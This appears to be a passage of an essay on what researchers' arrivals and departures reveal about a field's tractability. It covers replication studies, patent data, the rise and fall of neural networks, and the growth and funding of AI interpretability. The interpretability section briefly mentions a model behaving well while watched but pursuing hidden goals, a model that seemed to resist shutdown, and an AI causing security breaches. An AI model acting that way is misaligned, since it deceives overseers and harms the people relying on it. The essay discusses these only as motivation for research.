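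So repetition helped, as it had with the yeast proteins. Danchev and colleagues then tested whether it mattered who repeated the work. For 2,493 claims with several supporting papers, they measured *centralization*, which is high when a few people are authors on most of the papers about a claim and everyone else is on only one. The odds of replication for the most centralized claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralized. Among claims with many supporting papers, the predicted chance of replication was about 45% higher when the community was decentralized. A much-repeated claim from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from one paper, so the additional papers had added almost no evidence that it would replicate.

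The likely reason is that people rarely contradict themselves. Two papers about the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time when they shared an author, and 88.9% of the time when they didn't. Overlapping teams also tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work, so a mistake in either could affect all their papers.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) generalises the point. When scientists share data, methods and collaborators, they come to trust each other's work more. Science needs this trust, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence, as in an information cascade. The same argument applies to the research described here, because James Evans co-wrote all three papers, and Kang and colleagues cite Danchev's result in support of their own. Together, the papers are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations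 would be.

Danchev and colleagues studied single claims, so their result can be reconciled with Bettencourt and Kaiser's finding that successful fields, unlike cold fusion, form one network of co-authors. A field can have a connected network and still have many teams that check each other's claims. Independent teams are of limited help, though, if they all use the same weak test, as the many separate groups studying depression genes did.

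### Does more effort bring faster progress?

Researchers can measure progress in technology much more directly than by citations or replications. Engineers have recorded for decades how much computing or solar power a dollar buys. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) used such records to examine whether technologies that receive more effort improve faster.

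They compared 28 technologies. For each they had an improvement rate *k*, which comes from fitting the equation

performance after *t* years = starting performance × e^(*kt*)

The slowest had a *k* of 0.03, or about 3% a year, and the fastest had a *k* of 0.65, at which performance nearly doubles every year. They measured effort by counting US patents from 1976 to mid-2013, since companies that spend more on research tend to obtain more patents. The counts ranged from 154 to 149,491.

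The correlation between the number of patents and *k* was 0.33, which could be due to chance (p = 0.085). Taken at face value, this correlation means that effort accounts for about 11% of the variation in *k*. But 28 technologies are too few for a precise estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about 0.6.

Citations from other patents within three years of a patent's publication were a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.76. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, later found that the most reliable predictor was how central a technology's cited patents are in the whole network of patent citations. This centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates.

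Early citations were misleading for the heart paper but are a useful signal for patents, possibly because about 90% of patent citations are to inventions from other technologies, according to Benson and Magee. Early citations to a patent may therefore be closer to a measure of diffusion than of popularity within a field.

Borrowing between technologies may also explain why the amount of effort predicts so little. A technology can improve because of materials, software or scientific findings that other people developed for other purposes. In Benson and Magee's account, this shared knowledge is available to every technology, and the fastest to improve are those best able to use it, perhaps because they have fewer parts that interfere with each other or gain more from being made smaller. But they admit that patents may be a poor measure of effort.

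The history of each technology offers another test. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found that steady exponential improvement over time fitted all 28 technologies well. When they used the number of patents to predict performance instead, the fit was very poor for nine. A good fit for the others is ambiguous, because if patents and performance both grow exponentially, each will appear to predict the other even if neither affects it. Technologies whose patents did not grow exponentially are therefore more informative. In the paper's 2014 working-paper version, these technologies still improved at a steady rate.

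*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the approach to 1,757 technologies covering 97% of US patents. The estimated rates run from 1.9% a year, for hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for some network software, and again depend little on the number of patents. This adds less evidence than the sample size suggests, because Singh and colleagues estimated the rates from patent citations instead of measuring them. They used a relationship that earlier studies had found in about 30 technologies.

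None of these studies examined a surge. A patent count covering 37 years measures how large a technology is, and it would be the same whether the inventors arrived steadily or all at once. All 28 technologies also improved, so the sample includes no failed field like alchemy. Comparing technologies also doesn't show how tractable any one of them is. Doubling the number of people working on batteries could speed up progress on them, even if computer chips still improved faster with half as many people.

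The Second World War provides a better test of added effort, because governments increased production for military reasons rather than because costs were falling. Singh and colleagues cite a study by François Lafond and others, which found that growing production experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of American military products in those years. Added effort therefore probably helped, but about half of the improvement seems to have come from elsewhere.

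## Neural networks: a deserted field that later worked

A funder also can't safely conclude that a problem is intractable just because researchers are leaving it. The best-known example is neural networks, which many researchers abandoned in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, yet nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that send signals to each other through connections of different strengths, or *weights*. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers to a set of examples. The early rival to neural networks was *symbolic AI*, in which programmers instead represent knowledge as symbols and write rules for manipulating them.

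### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a network called the *perceptron* with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. Only the weights between the intermediate and output units could change. An output unit added up its weighted signals and fired if the total was above a threshold. When it gave a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to move the total toward the correct side of the threshold.

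Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights performs a task correctly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. But for some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is *exclusive or* (XOR), where a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire only if exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The unit then has to meet four conditions:

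| Inputs | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | Yes | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0, 1 | Yes | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1, 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find weights that meet all the conditions.

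One *hidden* unit, placed between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. It receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. One active input gives the output unit a total of 1, so it fires, but two active inputs give it 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't. These weights are easy to choose by hand, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable procedure for a network with hidden units to learn them.

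### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Minsky had worked on neural networks before becoming a leader of symbolic AI. The XOR problem predates the book. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that J. K. Hawkins used it in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks.

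Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. They studied how many points of a picture an intermediate unit must take input from for the perceptron to compute a given property of the whole picture. To compute whether the number of black points is odd or even, at least one unit must take input from every point. (With two points, this is XOR.) To compute whether the black points form a single connected figure, some unit must take input from a number of points that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. The perceptron was supposed to combine many pieces of local evidence, so needing a unit that covers the whole picture defeats the purpose. An ordinary computer program can compute both properties easily.

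Their proof about connectedness, for units that each cover only a small area, resembles the XOR argument. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and a change at either end would join them, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces. Each change alone must raise the perceptron's total above the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add. Making both therefore raises the total even further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

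These proofs are correct, but they do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about those networks, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that the simple perceptron had only ever been a first step.

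### Who left, and why

Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that two of the three main American groups had left the field several years before the book appeared, though the book is usually said to have emptied the field.

One was Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University. It had a good training rule for a single layer and spent years looking for one that would work for several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." The single-layer rule was working very well in radio antennas, and around 1965 Widrow moved to that kind of engineering. The rule later became standard in modems. The other group, at the Stanford Research Institute, also failed to find a rule for several layers. It was running out of money too, and by 1966 it had turned to robotics and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the methods of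 symbolic AI.

Rosenblatt carried on but could not get the money for a large machine. The Office of Naval Research gave only small grants. Large grants came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which favoured symbolic AI and supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky had written the book partly because they thought research on neural networks was wasting money and effort. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

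Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to believe *Perceptrons* had ruled out further progress because symbolic AI became an institution with its own funding and authority. The dates at least partly support him. However, his approach treats technical superiority as a result of controversy and never as the reason one side wins, so it cannot show whether the researchers who left the field were right.

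His interviews are more useful for that. The two Stanford groups left after years of failing at a problem that they had correctly identified as the important one. Like the chemists who gave up cold fusion after testing their own cells, they were acting largely on their own evidence, although Minsky had been criticising perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s and had advised the Stanford Research Institute. A student who avoided neural networks in 1975 because of the book's reputation added almost nothing to that evidence. (The same distinction matters for the researchers who have left theoretical alignment work.)

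### Backpropagation and the crowd of the 1980s

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a way to train networks with several layers. The units give graded signals instead of simply firing or not, so a small change in any weight slightly changes the network's error. After each example, the procedure works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the error would respond to a change in each weight. It then updates every weight:

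new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Perceptrons had all-or-nothing units, so a small change in a weight usually didn't change the output, and backpropagation would have given no guidance on how to adjust the weights. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates earlier versions of backpropagation to 1963 and 1976, but neither drew a surge of researchers.

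The number of neural network researchers grew from 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988, according to a count that Olazaran cites. About 60 people attended a neural network meeting in 1985, and 160 attended its successor in 1986. The first large international conference had 1,500 attendees in 1987, and the second had 2,200 a year later. At the 1986 meeting, a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from the 1960s. Widrow was in the audience and had to raise his hand and introduce himself, because nobody there knew who he was.

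DARPA considered spending $390 million over eight years, but approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research, Craig Fields, called the programme a gamble. He said people believed that large networks would do well on large problems even though small networks did poorly on small problems, but that the theory was not good enough to support this belief. The belief turned out to be correct, but showing this took more than twenty years.

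### The second decline

Networks with many layers remained slow and hard to train, and during the 1990s many machine-learning researchers moved to other methods. A popular one was the support vector machine, which had a clearer theory and worked well on the small datasets of the time.

Counts of papers do not show this decline clearly. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compared the academic influence of publications on neural networks and on symbolic AI, and found neural networks clearly ahead from the mid-1990s. But symbolic AI was also in a slump, and the comparison does not show whether researchers left neural networks for other kinds of machine learning. It also includes papers by engineers who used small networks as a tool without trying to improve them. So the field was not literally empty. Much of the evidence that leading researchers had abandoned it comes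 from the recollections of those who stayed.

Some of them found support in Canada. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) accepted a proposal from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It reportedly cost about $10 million over ten years, less than a third of what DARPA had approved for 28 months in the 1980s. In *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Sandusky (2024) lists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng among the programme's early members and says that its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 places. The school has since had more than 2,700 participants, and CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* shows that the institute has renewed the programme four times.

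People tell this story because the programme succeeded. A fair estimate of the return on small grants to unpopular fields would also have to include the fields that received similar grants and failed.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its annual competition gave programs 1.2 million of them to learn from, and then asked them to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, while the best rival entry had 26.2%. (A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered the figures as 17% and about 27%.)

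According to the same interviewee, established computer vision researchers had just seen ten years of their own refinements become obsolete, and they objected that such a network could not work. Many soon switched to neural networks. Attendance at NeurIPS, the main conference for neural networks and machine learning, rose from under 2,000 in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2019. By then the decisive evidence was public, so a funder could learn little from the growth in attendance.

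### Why an old idea began to work

At the presentation of the 2012 result, Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. According to the interviewee, LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same". That was only a slight exaggeration, since the network had layers of the kind LeCun had used and its designers trained it by backpropagation.

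The biggest change had been in the supply of data and computing power. The web provided the photographs for ImageNet. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, could do the many simple multiplications in a neural network at the same time. According to Hooker, a 2012 project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another project did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

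Krizhevsky's network took five to six days to train on two GPUs. Judging by peak speeds alone, the fastest computer of 1969 would have needed more than a thousand years, and a leading supercomputer of 1988 about 18 years.

Training methods had improved too. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used a simpler type of unit that learned faster, and they switched off units at random during training so that the network would not just memorise its examples. Methods kept improving after 2012. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* cites an OpenAI report that training a network to the same standard took 44 times less computation by 2020.

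### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her account, neural networks lost out for decades because ordinary processors handled their calculations badly and the popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited symbolic methods. Several groups built special computers for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but they had too few customers to fund the next version. The games industry later funded graphics chips for its own purposes, and these happened to suit neural networks.

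*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (August 2026) applies the argument to backpropagation. It attributes part of backpropagation's dominance to its fit with current chips, on which training rules closer to the brain's usually run less efficiently. Those rules might also be worse in themselves, but we can't tell from their efficiency on today's chips.

Critics think Hooker gives luck too large a role. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues, with some admitted overstatement for effect, that successful methods adapt general principles of intelligence, which brains also use, to whatever hardware exists, and that physical limits also shape the hardware. In Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe another objection, that the methods that gain most from more computing power will win in the end, so neural networks won "fair and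 square". They are not fully persuaded, because an idea that needs a different kind of chip may never get a proper test.

This dispute is mainly about whether neural networks deserved to win. Hooker and her critics agree that an idea needs suitable hardware before it can work, and this is the important point for a funder. If they are right, departures from a field partly reflect how well it suits the tools available at the time.

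Supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. The excuse is more credible when supporters say in advance what is missing, as Hinton and others did in the early 1980s when they argued that neural networks needed machines that could do many calculations at once. Computing was also becoming cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so a funder could expect the shortage to ease.

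### Were the leavers wrong?

One view is that the researchers who left in the 1960s misjudged the field. The calculus behind backpropagation was centuries old, and computers of the time could have trained a small network with hidden units. The other view is that they were right about what was possible with the machines they had. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless then. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* adds that special hardware for large networks would have required more silicon than anyone could afford.

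Two kinds of experiment could help separate these explanations. If old methods work well on new machines, the machines were the main obstacle. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained ordinary networks on GPUs with standard backpropagation and set a record for recognising handwritten digits. If new methods do much better with the old data and a network of the old size, earlier researchers missed something they could have used. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and added modern training methods. Its error rate fell from about 4% to 1.6%, but further large gains seemed to require more data and a bigger network.

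Both explanations are therefore partly true, but the limits of the machines and data seem to matter more. The strongest evidence is that researchers had backpropagation and plenty of colleagues after 1986, and still needed 26 years to win at ImageNet. If Widrow had discovered backpropagation in 1965, he could probably have used it to solve small problems, but not to recognise ordinary photographs.

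Knowing what the researchers who left predicted at the time would also help. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute told Olazaran that he had still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but thought his group had gone about as far as it could. That was a good judgement if he held it in 1966, but he was speaking after the revival of the 1980s. Those who left in the 1990s had less excuse, since LeCun's networks were already reading handwritten digits and computers were improving quickly.

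Nilsson's distinction between now and later is what a funder needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of fields are tractable now, 20% will become tractable with later tools, and 60% never will. Suppose also that researchers desert 20% of the fields that are tractable now and 70% of the others, because they cannot yet tell which of those have a future. A funder who sees researchers deserting a field should then revise the estimates as follows:

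| | Before | After researchers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable now | 20% | 7% |
| Tractable later | 20% | 23% |
| Never tractable | 60% | 70% |

The departures are good evidence against spending heavily on the field now, but they don't change the odds that it will work later rather than never, which remain 1 to 3.

Neural networks make a deserted field's return seem more likely than it is, because few people write about fields that stayed deserted. One example from AI is *Lisp machines*, computers designed specially to run LISP. Several companies sold them in the 1980s, when symbolic AI was popular, but the market collapsed towards the end of the decade and never recovered. Cheaper computing, which rescued neural networks, removed most of the reason to build Lisp machines, because ordinary computers became fast enough to run the same programs for less money.

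## Interpretability: how many people and how much money came, and why

AI companies sell neural networks that work well but that nobody fully understands. Interpretability researchers try to explain how these networks reach their answers, and their subfield is now one of the largest in AI alignment.

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It contains billions of numbers called weights, and it answers a question by doing simple arithmetic with them. The intermediate results are its *activations*. Researchers can read every weight and activation, but to a person these are just long lists of numbers. Most alignment researchers now use "interpretability" to mean *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what those numbers do.

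Researchers can run experiments on a model that no neuroscientist can run on a brain, because they can repeat the same computation and change one thing at a time. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one such experiment to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, a researcher asks it which sport Babe Ruth played and makes one part of the model behave as if the question had been about Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part probably supplies the fact.

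Alignment researchers hope to use interpretability to catch a model that behaves well while people are watching but is pursuing some other goal. Its activations might reveal this even if its answers never do.

### From a handful to a few hundred

Wiblin said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probably a handful of people had worked on mechanistic interpretability five years earlier, and that potentially hundreds did by 2025. Nanda put the number at "a couple of hundred people". Growth from ten people to 200 over those five years would be about 80% a year. But neither of them explained who they included, and a headcount gives a student who spends one summer on a project the same weight as a full-time researcher.

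An estimate in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time, avoids that problem in principle. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed organisations that do technical AI safety research. For each one, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced, and then made an "intuitive guess". The list has 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. McAleese classed ten of these as interpretability organisations, and they have 122 FTEs, or 20%. (The rows add up to 629 with three organisations that have closed, although the total printed below them is 645.)

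McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its 2025 size since the year it opened. Applying that rule to the rows gives a rough history:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability FTEs | 0 | 40 | 57 | 65 | 122 | 122 |
| All technical AI safety FTEs | 154 | 264 | 386 | 522 | 605 | 604 |
| Interpretability's share | 0% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 20% |

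On these figures, interpretability grew by about 32% a year after 2021, but its share of the AI safety field rose only from 15% to 20%. Much of its growth would therefore reflect the growth of the field as a whole. One reader of McAleese's post estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If that is right, interpretability barely kept up with AI research in general.

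But the historical figures depend heavily on Anthropic, which opened in 2021 and which the rule credits with 40 interpretability researchers from the start. If it had only five that year, interpretability's share in 2021 was 2%, and the later rise was steep. The zero for 2020 is also wrong. Chris Olah and others had already found individual units in image-recognition networks that respond to curves, but they worked at organisations that McAleese puts in other categories or leaves out. Interpretability probably did surge, since even a generous count for 2020 is tiny, but a growth rate calculated from these rows would be unreliable.

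The 2026 figure is extrapolated from McAleese's finding that technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, interpretability would grow from 122 FTEs to about 148. That could easily be too low. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 FTEs in the whole field for 2025, but the later count found 604. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising as more organisations are found, and estimated that the true current total might be 50–100% higher. If the same applies to interpretability, it had between 220 and 300 FTEs in 2026.

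A contractor spent several weeks in spring 2026 mapping the whole AI safety field for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, and described the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). One funder was listed in senior positions at several organisations, which they also advised. Staff lists omitted contractors. MATS planned to publish the totals later in the year.

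### One organisation, one category

McAleese puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 FTEs at Anthropic therefore count as interpretability, although the company also does other kinds of safety research. All 30 at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, although Nanda's interpretability team is there. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which announced that team's change of direction, had eight authors, so the count of zero interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind is too low by at least several people.

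The two errors partly cancel. If half of the 40 at Anthropic and ten of the 30 at Google DeepMind work on interpretability, the subfield has 112 FTEs, or 19% of the total. Other plausible guesses move the share further. If none of Anthropic's 40 count as interpretability researchers but all stay in the total, the share falls to 14%. If all 40 count, along with ten people each from Google DeepMind, MATS and Apart Research, which McAleese classes as miscellaneous, it rises to 25%.

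McAleese may also have missed many people at the large companies. Readers were surprised at how few the count included, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that the numbers could be too low and said that people who work on safety only part of the time are hard to include. Adding safety staff who don't work on interpretability would lower its share, even though the number of interpretability researchers would stay the same.

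Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety sorts people by line of research instead of employer. Its *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) entry estimates that 30–60 FTEs work on using simple interpretability tools to solve immediate safety problems. This covers only one interpretability agenda, so dividing it by McAleese's 604 would not give interpretability's share. The people named include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is a full-time interpretability researcher. Adding up the names under every agenda would probably count many people several times.

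Counting projects avoids assigning each organisation to a single category, since some of its projects can be in interpretability and others elsewhere. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the projects and mentors on offer at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, four programmes where newcomers do supervised research, and tagged each with its themes. But a share of projects is not comparable with McAleese's 20%, because a project may have several themes, and a part-time project lasting a few months counts as much as a longer one.

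Garg thinks of each project as a bet by the senior people who offer it. A long list of interpretability projects therefore shows what mentors want to supervise. It says less about what newcomers would choose, especially if there are too few places to go round. (Garg had mostly been applying for short research jobs in AI safety without success.)

### New people or a new label?

Some of the growth could be existing work under a new name, as some of the oncogene funding may have been. *Probes* are a likely example. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Nanda told Wiblin that probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability. They are now among the main tools of pragmatic interpretability, so a researcher who has trained probes for ten years could have joined the subfield without changing their work.

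The label "interpretability" now also covers work that does not look inside a model. When Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down, a colleague read the model's written reasoning and then changed its instructions to see what happened, which answered the question, so the team stopped there.

Dates can mislead too. McAleese dates David Bau's interpretability group to 2022, but Bau had been publishing on the inner workings of neural networks for several years before that. Headcounts also don't show when people keep the same label but change their work. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain networks completely, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now concentrates on safety uses within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

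Still, relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the growth. Six of the ten interpretability organisations McAleese lists opened in 2024, and they have 57 of the 122 FTEs. Some of their staff came from older groups (Nick Cammarata went from OpenAI to Goodfire, for example), but the fellowships have also trained people who had never done this kind of research.

Papers are easier to count than people, but they have the same labelling problem, and it is even harder to estimate the amount of work from them. One paper on finding a model's hidden goals, which the Shallow Review lists under pragmatic interpretability, has 35 authors, more than the review's lower estimate of full-time researchers in the entire agenda.

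### Grants and company money

Philanthropic grants are rarely labelled by subfield. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas of technical AI safety. Several of those areas were in interpretability, but the total does not show how much interpretability received.

Money can also pass through intermediaries. The MATS contractor gives the example of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, some of which do not work on AI. Adding up the budgets of the funder, the intermediary and the groups would count some of the same dollars two or three times.

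Company investment is easier to see because companies announce it. Goodfire, a start-up that opened in 2024, sells interpretability tools. It raised $50 million in April 2025, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round that SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates to 5 February 2026. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over four times that valuation.

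The two rounds come to about $7 million for each of the 29 people McAleese counted at Goodfire. A company raises money in large amounts and spends it over years, partly on computers, so the money raised makes the research seem to be growing faster than it is.

The investors are also not independent of each other. Anthropic, which has the largest interpretability group on McAleese's list, invested in the first round. Five of the other named investors in that round, including Menlo Ventures and B Capital, invested again in the second. They had presumably seen more of the company by then, so their decision to reinvest is some evidence of its promise, but they also had an earlier investment to protect.

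Venture capitalists and alignment funders want different things. An investor does well if customers pay for a tool that helps them debug an AI system, even if the tool could never detect a system that was deliberately hiding its goals. Venture capitalists also expect many of their companies to fail, and will invest for a small chance of a very large profit.

OpenAI's interest is more relevant, because it arose from a safety problem. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire repeatedly in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to find out why the company's AI had caused security breaches. The breaches explain why OpenAI wanted interpretability to work, but a company in trouble may pay for a solution with only a modest chance of working. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive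 was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A funder would learn more from reading that research than from the price OpenAI considered.

Spending inside the large companies is mostly not public, and a count of grants or investments would not include it. One exception to this secrecy is a project by Nanda's team to build *sparse autoencoders* for Gemma 2, a Google language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. The project took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, a leading model of 2020.

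*A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, and finds that money and research attention usually arrive years apart. Dating the interpretability surge by Goodfire's funding, for example, would place it in 2025 and 2026, well after the first wave of researchers had arrived.

### Reasons to join that do not depend on success

The simplest explanation for why so many people joined is that interpretability suits beginners. Nanda advises people to start with two-week projects and not to worry about abandoning them. MATS can take people from no experience to a conference paper in a few months. Much other alignment research has no obvious first project, and someone can spend a year on it without finding out whether they are making progress.

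So interpretability is easy to work on, whether or not anyone will ever be able to tell from a large model's activations that it is lying. Quick feedback would also help researchers solve the main problem, but only if the quick results are relevant to it.

The practical obstacles are also low. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin mentions the free ARENA tutorials and Nanda's guides, and adds that beginners need less computing power than for most machine-learning research. Nanda thinks basic linear algebra and good intuition are enough to start. Oncogene researchers had made their field similarly easy to enter, with manuals, courses and free DNA probes.

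A third attraction is the low career risk. People who train small networks and take them apart learn much of what a machine-learning engineer needs to know, so if interpretability comes to nothing, they can take a well-paid engineering job in the industry. A specialist in the mathematics of idealised agents has fewer alternatives. People who already know machine learning may also choose interpretability because it uses their skills. In either case, the decision to join shows only that the career makes sense.

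Interpretability is also respectable. An academic can publish it and explain it to colleagues without first persuading them that AI might take over the world. Managers at AI companies, who mostly come from machine learning, know how to judge it, which is harder with more philosophical work. This helps explain why interpretability grew faster than theory. It is a weaker explanation for why interpretability did so well compared with the many other kinds of safety research that look like ordinary machine learning. Companies have been even more interested in training methods that make a model more obedient, because those improve the product directly.

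Each of these attractions would be nearly as strong if interpretability were intractable. There is fairly good evidence that they exist, but poor evidence of how much each one matters. Most of the latter comes from the impressions of people who run training programmes or have talked to many newcomers. A survey asking recent entrants what else they considered, and why they turned it down, would be more useful than another headcount.

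### Early results, belief and profit

Other reasons for joining do bear on whether the work can succeed. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had found it depressing to hear that neural networks were black boxes nobody could understand. Then he came across Olah's work on image-recognition networks, and it seemed plausible to him that people could understand them completely.

Nanda later produced one of the admired results himself. He studied the weights of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). He found that the network used a method nobody had taught it, which was to represent numbers as waves and combine them using trigonometric identities.

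A result like that is more likely if networks are generally understandable, so it is some evidence of tractability. It is hard to say how much, because the task was simple and had a neat mathematical structure, and a large language model might have few parts as tidy. As with the superconductors, a funder who already knows the result learns nothing more about tractability from hearing that it inspired 50 students.

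People may also have joined because they believed the work would succeed. If they had good private reasons to believe this, their arrival would give a funder strong evidence that the work is tractable. But Nanda says even in his more ambitious days he saw "a good chance this fails", and went ahead because the potential impact was so large. By 2025 he had moved from aiming for a low chance of an incredibly big deal to aiming for a high chance of a medium one. If other researchers reason as Nanda did, a person's arrival shows that they consider the problem important and not hopeless, which is much weaker than expecting to solve it.

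Alignment researchers disagree most about whether profit explains the funding. On one view, AI companies pay for interpretability because understanding a model helps them make it more capable, and they cite safety because it sounds better. If so, they would keep funding interpretability even if it did little for alignment.

The main objection to the commercial explanation is that interpretability had produced no well-known gain in capability by the time it became popular. For instance, steering a model's behaviour with sparse autoencoders was not clearly better than using simpler methods. A company that only wanted better models had more direct ways to spend the money. Supporters of the explanation reply that engineers who understand networks better may make better decisions, even if they cannot trace those decisions to a particular paper. That is possible but very hard to check, and companies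 tend to underinvest in benefits they cannot trace.

A related suggestion is that companies use interpretability to recruit. They can offer an internship in it, see how good someone is, and later move that person to product work. This may well affect which internships exist, but it does not show that companies run whole research teams for that purpose. They could recruit engineers more cheaply by advertising for engineers.

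The commercial explanation looks stronger now than it did before Goodfire's funding rounds, at least for start-ups, but it can't account for the first few years of growth, when there was little to sell. Unlike the appeal of a good tutorial, a commercial motive depends partly on results, since customers will eventually stop paying for tools that do nothing, though the results customers need are different from those needed for alignment.

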